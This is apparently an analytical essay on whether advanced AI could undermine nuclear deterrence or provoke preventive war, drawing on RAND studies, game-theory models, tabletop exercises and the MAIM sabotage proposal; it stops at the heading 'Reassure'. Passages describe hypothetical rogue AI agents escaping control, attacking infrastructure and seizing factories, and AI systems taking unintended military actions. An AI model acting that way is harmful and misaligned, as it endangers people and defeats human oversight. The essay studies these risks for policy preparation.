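Pruet and colleagues mention superconducting sensors as one possible way to find submarines. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances but need extreme cooling. AI is starting to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though researchers had not confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

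Even a breakthrough in magnetic sensing would face a physical limit, because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect a submarine from ten times as far away. Covering the whole ocean would take more than 100 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, or a little over a million with a range of ten kilometres. An attacker who knew roughly where the submarines patrolled would need far fewer, but would still have to build the sensors, put many of them in hostile waters and keep the enemy from disabling them.

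Manufacturing and sea trials also limit how much AI can speed up the programme. If they take up a fifth of the time and AI does everything else instantly, it will go only five times faster. For the programme to go ten times faster, they would have to take up no more than a tenth. Pruet and colleagues offer their scenario as an illustration, and say the technical uncertainty is too great to quantify how far AI will shorten such timescales.

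I would not count on existing submarines staying hidden for their full service lives.

 

Sensing could improve faster than navies can respond, and they can't easily make a submarine designed in the 2010s quieter or less magnetic. But an attacker would still have to find every submarine at once. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make victory meaningless.

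### An attack out of the blue

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale makes the most detailed case against Fearon. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and doesn't require superintelligence. In it, AI makes weapons research and production so much cheaper that the United States or China can afford huge satellite networks and missile defences based mostly on known technology.

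The attack comes in peacetime, without a crisis to warn the victim, which makes the attacker's task much simpler than the one Fearon describes. Silos don't move, most submarines are in port, bombers are at their airfields, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

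An example with 200 targets shows why the submarines still matter so much. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 195 fixed targets and an 80 percent chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea. It then has about an 82 percent chance of destroying all the fixed targets, but only a 27 percent chance of destroying all 200.

Missile defence is meant to stop whatever survives, but it would struggle against a submarine. If one submarine fires 200 warheads at a defence that has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one gets through.

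Current defences fall far short of that standard. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing six at each warhead would stop it about 99 percent of the time if misses were independent, but 44 interceptors would then cover only seven warheads.

pimpale thinks a superpower with AI could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum essay, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600, because most interceptors will be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. By that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together, and fewer Russian or American missiles, which are faster. That could be enough if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the enemy's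 arsenal, but not if most of it had survived.

Some of pimpale's assumptions about AI already look cautious. The scenario has AI completing multi-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s, though the best public models could do so about half the time on METR's tests by November 2026. But pimpale recognises that physical experiments would eventually limit research, however capable the AI became.

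Surprise is the weakest part of the plan. Rivals would notice 100,000 new satellites, even if the attacker disguised them as data centres, and pimpale estimates that the whole effort would take two to five years. A worried government could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers within days or weeks. The attacker might try to slow the victim's response with cyberattacks, assassinations or a staged attack by a third party, but each adds a step that nobody can rehearse. The scenario shows that a careless nuclear power could become vulnerable, but not that an alert one would.

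### Can defenders keep up?

States don't always adapt in time. Winter-Levy describes research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became quite good at following these submarines, partly because many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. pimpale writes that the United States could track almost all of them, but Winter-Levy thinks the US never came close enough to make a splendid first strike possible.

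An AI lead could make the next such period more dangerous. Pimpale expects the attacker to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent another. This is a good reply where both sides depend on research, but it is less convincing where the countermeasure is simple. Lalwani points out that a state can hide launchers under netting, build decoy vehicles, or move its launchers at night and under cloud. The attacker may need a new kind of sensor to counter a few thousand dollars' worth of netting.

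*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear weapons mainly as a way to buy time. A state with its own advanced AI can use that time to strengthen its forces, which buys more time, while a state without it eventually falls too far behind. The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little AI, and might eventually collapse under economic pressure as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

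North Korea counts against the claim about Russia. It depends on China for food and coal, but nobody has made it give up its weapons. A government can apparently stay in power and keep a working deterrent through extreme economic failure. If Russia did collapse, that would look more like RAND's second problem, a shift in the balance of power, than like a wonder weapon.

The claim about smaller powers is stronger, because an attacker would have fewer targets and so fewer chances to fail. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on four submarines, and it normally keeps at least one at sea. An attacker who caught the other three in port would have to find only that one. If the chance of finding it were 60 percent, the chance of disarming Britain would be close to 60 percent too. Fearon's point that an enormous number of things must go right is much weaker in this case, although the attacker would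 also have to consider how Britain's nuclear-armed allies would respond.

His conclusion applies only to states with "well-postured nuclear forces". For the United States, Russia and probably China, the evidence favours him unless one country gains a very large lead and its rivals fail to react. Against a country with one submarine at sea, or a few dozen launchers and poor decoys, AGI could plausibly give an otherwise hopeless attack some chance of success, though the attack would still be reckless.

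### When the deterrent only weakens

Even if AGI could not disarm a nuclear-armed state, Fearon accepts that it might reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation. Even if the expected loss fell from 50 cities to five, no sane government would accept that to win a border dispute. But in a crisis, leaders who thought nuclear war was coming anyway might see a strong reason to strike first, and their opponents would know it. Fearon considers this mutual fear more likely than a planned attack, and the fear could arise even from a mistaken belief about what AGI can do.

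The remedies also carry risks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect threatened states to consider giving more people the authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, where no missile defence could stop it, hoping that the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter everyone. If such a system had a 0.5 percent chance of a disastrous accident each year, the chance over 20 years would be almost 10 percent.

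According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the less confident a nuclear state is that it can retaliate, the more likely it seems to adopt military AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. So even a modest improvement in an enemy's ability to find submarines could make nuclear war more likely without enabling any state to win one.

This is compatible with Geist's argument in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. A policymaker who concludes from Geist's or Fearon's work that AGI poses little nuclear danger has misread it.

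An AGI power might also gain a lot without threatening its rivals' nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. They think a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the winner with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Those might decide many wars in which neither side dared to use nuclear weapons.

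In this respect, Fearon worries most about Taiwan. Better AI targeting could help China destroy American aircraft and missiles in the western Pacific early in a war. He recommends protecting these forces as a state protects its nuclear forces, by moving, hiding and dispersing them. If both sides had AGI, he guesses that defenders would benefit more, since attackers must cross open ground or water where better sensors can detect them.

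*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower way around deterrence. The leading state makes a series of small demands, backed by overwhelming conventional forces and persuasive propaganda, and keeps each one below the level that would justify nuclear retaliation. Fearon would reply that the weaker state can raise the risk of nuclear war whenever a demand threatens a vital interest. But its leaders would have to recognise which demand did so, and the stronger state would be trying to keep any of them from looking vital.

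## Can belief in a wonder weapon cause a war even if none exists?

A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to get a wonder weapon could start a preventive war, attacking now to stop the rival from becoming more dangerous later. Mueller, the RAND political scientist, considers this the route to war most relevant to the AGI race. He argues in Kreps and colleagues that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Fearon's argument that AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would therefore do little to prevent such a war unless the frightened government accepted it.

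Suppose China's leaders expect an American company to build AGI within a year, and expect the United States to turn it into a weapon China can't resist. If they wait, they may face demands they can't refuse. The United States could promise not to make such demands, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had the weapon. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (Fearon, 1995) explains that a state that expects to decline may prefer to fight now, even if both sides understand the situation perfectly, because the rising state can't commit itself to restraint. China's leaders would then ask whether attacking American data centres, power stations or researchers could stop the project, and whether China could bear the consequences.

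States could go to war over a wonder weapon that never existed. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the stated grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American inspectors reported the next year that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses how leaders might decide whether to launch a preventive attack over AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes four variables from the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: what shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

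To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China's leaders see an 80 percent chance that the United States will get the weapon, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to dominate China. If domination would be a loss of 100 points, waiting has an expected loss of 40 points. An attack that halved the chance of the United States getting the weapon would reduce that loss by 20 points. But if the attack had a 10 percent chance of causing a general war, and that war would be a loss of 300 points, attacking would also add an expected loss of 30 points, so the leaders would wait.

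If they became almost sure of American hostility and raised the 50 percent to 90, waiting would lose them 72 points. Attacking would then prevent a loss of 36 points and still cause a loss of 30, so they would attack, although they had learned nothing new about the weapon. If the weapon was never possible, they would have risked a general war without preventing any loss.

### Deterrence also has to fail

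Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that the AGI race can lead to more wars only if two things happen. The race must make leaders more interested in using force, for instance by making them feel insecure or invincible. Deterrence must also fail, so that they decide to use force despite the likely consequences. In the example, China's leaders would be just as frightened of the weapon if the chance of general war were 20 percent instead of 10, but they would wait because attacking would lose them 60 points.

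Iraq fits Mueller's argument, since it had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. But alarm doesn't always lead to an attack, even on a country without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Mueller thinks deterrence usually works. States have always had plenty of enemies, yet wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. This is a large exception, because a government that believes in a wonder weapon does believe that. Mueller notes that strategic desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he finds it plausible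 that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel similarly desperate.

They would also have options short of open war. A hacker could corrupt a training run, or an agent could sabotage a power line or kill a researcher. Mueller expects such attacks to be harder to deter than a missile strike because they are cheap and the victim may not know whom to blame. Even if the victim did know, the threat of damaging the attacker's AI programme in return might not deter the attack. Mueller and two RAND colleagues have compared this to chess, where a losing player may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

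But an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to stop a national AI industry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives this difficulty as one reason to reject mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole AI dominance. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay also questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Unreliable intelligence is a good reason not to attack, but it did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, and it would make a war over a weapon that doesn't exist more likely.

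China's leaders may not be frightened. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Bombing the laboratories they hoped to learn from would then make little sense. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. IAPS distinguishes whether American superintelligence would leave China powerless from whether China believes it would, and notes that some influential people in China are sceptical.

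### Is the danger ambiguity or speed?

Two contributors to the September 2025 volume disagree about when a mistaken attack would be most likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it would be during the long wait for AGI. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, preceded by a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. A government that can't tell whether a rival's programme is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own, which alarms the rival. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

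She thinks AI makes the uncertainty worse because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily inspect the datasets, private code and computing clusters where AI progress happens. She would therefore prefer AGI to come quickly, as long as governments can follow their rivals' progress through signs such as published test results and computing power used. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how an opponent will interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

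Brundage thinks the speed of the AI race is itself dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and start regular talks between their militaries, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage warns that if a government believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, it could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information.

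He calls such a war "preemptive", but Mueller would call it "preventive". Mueller reserves "preemptive" for a strike meant to get ahead of an attack the enemy is about to make. International law may permit such a strike, but it usually doesn't permit a preventive war.

Kreps and Brundage both fear that governments will know too little about each other. Kreps worries that this ignorance will last for decades, while Brundage worries that governments won't have time to correct it. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons makes Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years look too long. But Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows that the race isn't the open one she hoped for. A foreign government can see that progress is fast but not how far it has gone, which should worry both Kreps and Brundage.

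More openness would help most if the wonder weapon were imaginary. If Chinese scientists could examine an American model and see that it couldn't find submarines, for example, China would have less reason to attack. But if they saw that it could, openness would confirm China's fears. It would remove the uncertainty that Kreps worries about, but the United States still couldn't guarantee how it would use its new power, which is the problem Fearon's 1995 article describes.

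Uncertainty may also make the leading country more cautious. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. A country with a temporary lead wouldn't know how large it was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to take drastic action. For example, an American president who suspects that China is two months behind has little to gain from starting a war to exploit that lead.

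### Six routes to war

In their July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Mueller, Mitre, Burdette and their RAND colleague Lily Hoak examined six ways AI could contribute to a war. A wonder weapon, real or imagined, could play a part in three of them. A state that thought AI had made it much stronger might see new opportunities for aggression, while a state that feared a rival's gains might attack to prevent them. If AI reduced the lives and resources lost in fighting, leaders of either state might also be more willing to start a war.

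The other three routes don't require anyone to believe in a wonder weapon. Leaders might start a conflict abroad to distract people from economic upheaval that AI had caused at home. An AI system might take a military action that nobody intended. Or AI advisers might give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice. In Brundage's "flash war", a fast version of the accidental route, automated systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is happening.

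The four researchers concluded that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND's summary of the article, they expect what restrained leaders in the past to keep restraining them. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Human oversight of AI, international institutions and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

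Belief in a wonder weapon affects nuclear deterrence differently depending on whether the attacker fears its rival will get the weapon or thinks it already has the weapon itself. A state that attacks to stop its rival from getting the weapon still faces all of that rival's nuclear forces, because the weapon doesn't exist yet. The belief makes the state more willing to risk retaliation but doesn't reduce that risk. A state that thinks it already has the weapon may believe that its rival can no longer retaliate. It would then have a reason to attack and would no longer be deterred, even if the weapon would fail.

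This may help explain a finding by Burdette and Demelash. They examined three scenarios in which pressure to attack could lead to war, and judged war unlikely. But they thought a country was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. That makes the leading country, currently the United States, more likely to attack than discussions of a desperate China suggest.

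In the revised paper, as Clark quotes it, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever comes first. Mitre and Predd's scenario requires nearly the same conditions, but here leaders only have to believe in them. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging country can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

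Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They could tell leaders how powerful AI may become, which might make an attack more likely, or say little and leave leaders unprepared. The dilemma is less severe if a wonder weapon is unlikely, because an accurate account would then calm leaders. But Mueller points out that many companies and individuals who shape expectations about AGI want to attract investment, which gives them strong reasons to exaggerate. Chinese officials can also read Mitre and Predd's advice that the United States should be ready to seize the advantage.

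### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

RAND has also used game theory to study the race. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, invented the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

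Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked when two countries racing to AGI face a prisoner's dilemma. The countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff *B*.

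If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c* when AGI arrives, which represents the dangers of hasty development, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. A country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of winning, and the shared harm from haste is 10 points. The table shows the average result for each country, with Country 1's points first.

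| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 goes slowly, Country 1 gets 70 points by accelerating and 60 by going slowly too. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by going slowly. Country 1 therefore accelerates in either case, and so does Country 2. Each gets 50 points, when each could have had 60 if both had gone slowly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither country can do better by changing its strategy alone.

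A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), its extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*. In the example, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20 points, which is larger than *c*.

Now suppose haste is more dangerous and *c* is 30. A country that accelerates alone gets 50 points, less than the 60 it gets if both go slowly, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 points by doing the same and only 10 by going slowly. A country should therefore go slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If *c* were 100, it would need to be only 20 percent sure. Each country therefore needs to check what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation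 will depend on ways to share information and verify promises.

Belief in a wonder weapon could undo this cooperation. The model assumes that even the country that comes second gains something from AGI, but a country that expected the winner to dominate it would expect to lose by coming second. Suppose both countries believe coming second is worth −60 points instead of +20. The difference between winning and losing is now 160 points, so the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 160, or 40. That exceeds the cost of 30, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the weapon does not exist, they will each have received 30 points, half of what they could have had.

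It would be enough for one country to hold this belief. If only Country 1 held it, Country 1 would accelerate no matter what Country 2 did. Country 2, knowing this, would get 30 points by accelerating and 10 by going slowly, so it would accelerate even if it thought the wonder weapon was nonsense. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way, and suggest that later work could drop this assumption.

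They also examine a longer race in which the countries choose again in every round and AGI could arrive in any of them. Each country can then go slowly until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. Under the table's payoffs, a country that cheats gets 70 points if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, both countries accelerate from then on and the one that cheated can expect only 50. Going slowly is worth 60. Ignoring any income from AI along the way, cheating is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is above 50 percent.

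If both countries believed in the wonder weapon, going slowly would be worth 20 points. A country that cheated would get 50 if AGI arrived at once and 10 if it didn't, so cheating would be the better choice whenever the chance of AGI arriving in that round was above 25 percent. The countries would therefore give up on restraint earlier, while AGI still seemed fairly distant. Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint is easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, countries earn more from ordinary AI when both go slowly than when they race.

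### Adding the wonder weapon to the game

The countries in this model can speed up their own programmes, but they can't attack each other's. War appears only as one of the dangers in *c*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which RAND published in June, comes closer to modelling preventive attack. In its first game, the United States and China choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperating would give them the highest economic growth, but they sabotage each other.

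Root then adds to his model the wonder weapons that AGI breakthroughs might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. But the two countries already sabotage each other without the wonder weapon, so it can't be the original cause of the sabotage.

A wonder weapon can make the dilemma in such a game harder to escape. With the numbers in the table, a country gains 10 points by cheating on an agreement to go slowly, so a penalty slightly above 10 would stop it. If a wonder weapon makes coming second worth minus 60, cheating gains 30 points, and the penalty must be three times as large. Trade sanctions, for example, might deter a country from chasing an economic lead but not from trying to avoid domination.

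The last version of Root's model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to more countries. He finds that these could create conditions for the United States and China to cooperate on nonproliferation. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes possible if the shared danger is large enough compared with the prize. Repeated play can sustain restraint in their model but adds to the instability in Root's. It gives a country time to punish cheating, but it can also give a cheat time to build on its lead, and the payoffs determine which effect is stronger.

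Nobody has measured those payoffs. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", but the mathematics can't establish whether *A* is five times *B* or barely larger. They cite Mitre and Predd for the claim that the first country to reach AGI might gain a military advantage, so using their model as evidence that a wonder weapon is possible would be circular. Root's model can't provide that evidence either, because the weapon is one of its assumptions.

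Neither model can show how likely a war is, because that depends on what real leaders believe and how they behave when frightened. A small change in the assumptions can also reverse the result. Abraham and colleagues recognise that coming second might be better than coming first, because the second country can learn from the first's work and mistakes. *B* would then be larger than *A*, and a country would do best to go slowly whatever its rival did. If China's leaders saw AGI this way and American leaders believed in a wonder weapon, the United States would race while China was content to come second.

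## What did RAND advise the United States to do about it?

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd advised the United States to be ready to seize the advantage if a wonder weapon became possible. Fourteen months later, Frelinger and Mueller recommended a strategy they call "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make avoiding a strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AI takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

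RAND's advice became more defensive, though its researchers had made defensive arguments almost from the start. On 13 March 2025, twelve days before Mitre testified to the Senate, Mueller and two RAND colleagues published a warning against trying to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI. In July, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that America needs "more than innovation" to compete with China. They described five separate races between the two countries.

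### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has also asked officials what they would do. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let people practise for one.

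Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who discuss what to recommend. They then get a second briefing on how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. Note-takers record which questions the players argued about, what capabilities they lacked and what plans they wished someone had already written.

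Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to about 13 players per run.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading around the world, and are taking over factories.

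In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both. The players also looked for measures that would make sense against either attacker, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

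The *Two Moonshots* exercise was more directly about first-mover advantage. The first crisis was China's $200 billion programme. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI in ways that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

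This fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI could cause a conflict, but it doesn't show that the belief made these players aggressive. Someone who already distrusts China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend tough measures. To test whether the belief itself has an effect, RAND could randomly tell half the groups that the lead would last for decades and the other half that it would disappear in six months.

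All the players in these games are also on the American side, so their discussions can show which options Americans find attractive in a crisis, but not how Beijing would respond. Not all of them have experience in government. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials.

The exercises can't show whether a wonder weapon is possible, because RAND decides what AI can do in each scenario. They are better suited to preparing officials, and Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". For example, all four Robot Insurgency groups questioned whether the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of robots, vehicles and other connected machines. Officials can investigate that problem now, whatever they think about AGI.

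RAND has since used the format for other dangers and governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 people faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members.

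### Should states threaten to sabotage each other's AI?

The best-known rival to RAND's advice is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it gets that far. Every state knows this, so none should dare to bid openly for dominance, much as the nuclear powers have not dared to attack one another. They believe that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation,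 because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The sabotage would begin with spying to find out what to attack. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities.

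MAIM conflicts with Mitre and Predd's advice because it predicts that if China noticed the United States preparing to seize a wonder weapon, China would sabotage the attempt.

Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal in RAND's "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage". Mazarr repeats their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that either country could destroy enough of the other's AI industry, and they argue that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each government would have to watch its rival with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

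An example with invented numbers shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews a rival's AI programme every month, and a decisive breakthrough is close in one review out of 100. The agency raises the alarm in 90 percent of those cases, but also in 5 percent of the cases where no breakthrough is close. Only about 15 percent of its alarms will be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack when no breakthrough was close.

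The three RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to block it, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which held during the Cold War because neither side could get away with striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

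Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They also pointed out that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so MAIM would require little new from them.

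This is a reasonable answer to the charge of aggression, but a government acting in self-defence can still misread its intelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise concludes that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

RAND's objections are strongest against bombing and weakest against secret sabotage. A hacker who delays one training run doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets, and a mistaken cyberattack is less likely to start a war. But delaying one run would not stop a country with several advanced AI companies for long. In Root's first game, the United States and China sabotage each other, whereas under MAIM the threat is supposed to be enough.

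### Mueller's three ways to prevent an attack

If some governments may be tempted to attack AI projects, the United States needs a way to discourage them. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the options into three approaches: protecting the US AI industry, threatening to punish an attacker, and reassuring rivals that they have no need to attack.

The earlier example of a frightened China shows how each would work. China's leaders attacked because attacking would halve their expected loss of 72 points, a reduction of 36, while the 10 percent chance of general war would add only 30.

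Protection makes the attack less effective, and if the attack reduced the chance of the United States getting the weapon by only a quarter, it would save China 18 points and China would wait. A threat makes the attack more dangerous. If the chance of general war rose to 15 percent, the expected loss from war would be 45 points, and China would also wait. Reassurance makes waiting less frightening. If China's leaders put the chance of American domination at 60 percent instead of 90, attacking would save them only 24 points.

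#### Protect

The United States could shoot down incoming missiles, hide important facilities, strengthen them or build spares. Mueller notes that it would have to pay for most of this in advance, even if no one ever attacked. Tighter security and duplicate facilities could also slow AI research, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks coming first is vital. An attacker can also target whatever the defender has left exposed, such as a power line or a researcher's home.

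Protection also works poorly against attacks that are unlikely to start a war. Suppose a hacking operation has a 1 percent chance of causing a general war, an expected loss of 3 points for China. China would still gain if the operation reduced the chance of the United States getting the weapon by only a twentieth, which would save China 3.6 points.

Mueller counts striking first at an enemy's means of attack as part of this approach. A first strike could reduce the damage, but between the United States and China it might start the war it was meant to prevent.

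#### Threaten

Punishment may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Mueller thinks US nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack on the country's AI industry. Threats are harder to make credible against smaller attacks, such as corrupting a training run, because nobody would expect the United States to respond with nuclear war.

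A government can make a threat more believable by stating exactly what would trigger it. But an opponent then knows how far it can safely go, and leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide. Because threats do little to deter anonymous attackers, Mueller thinks getting better at tracing attacks is clearly worthwhile.

#### Reassure

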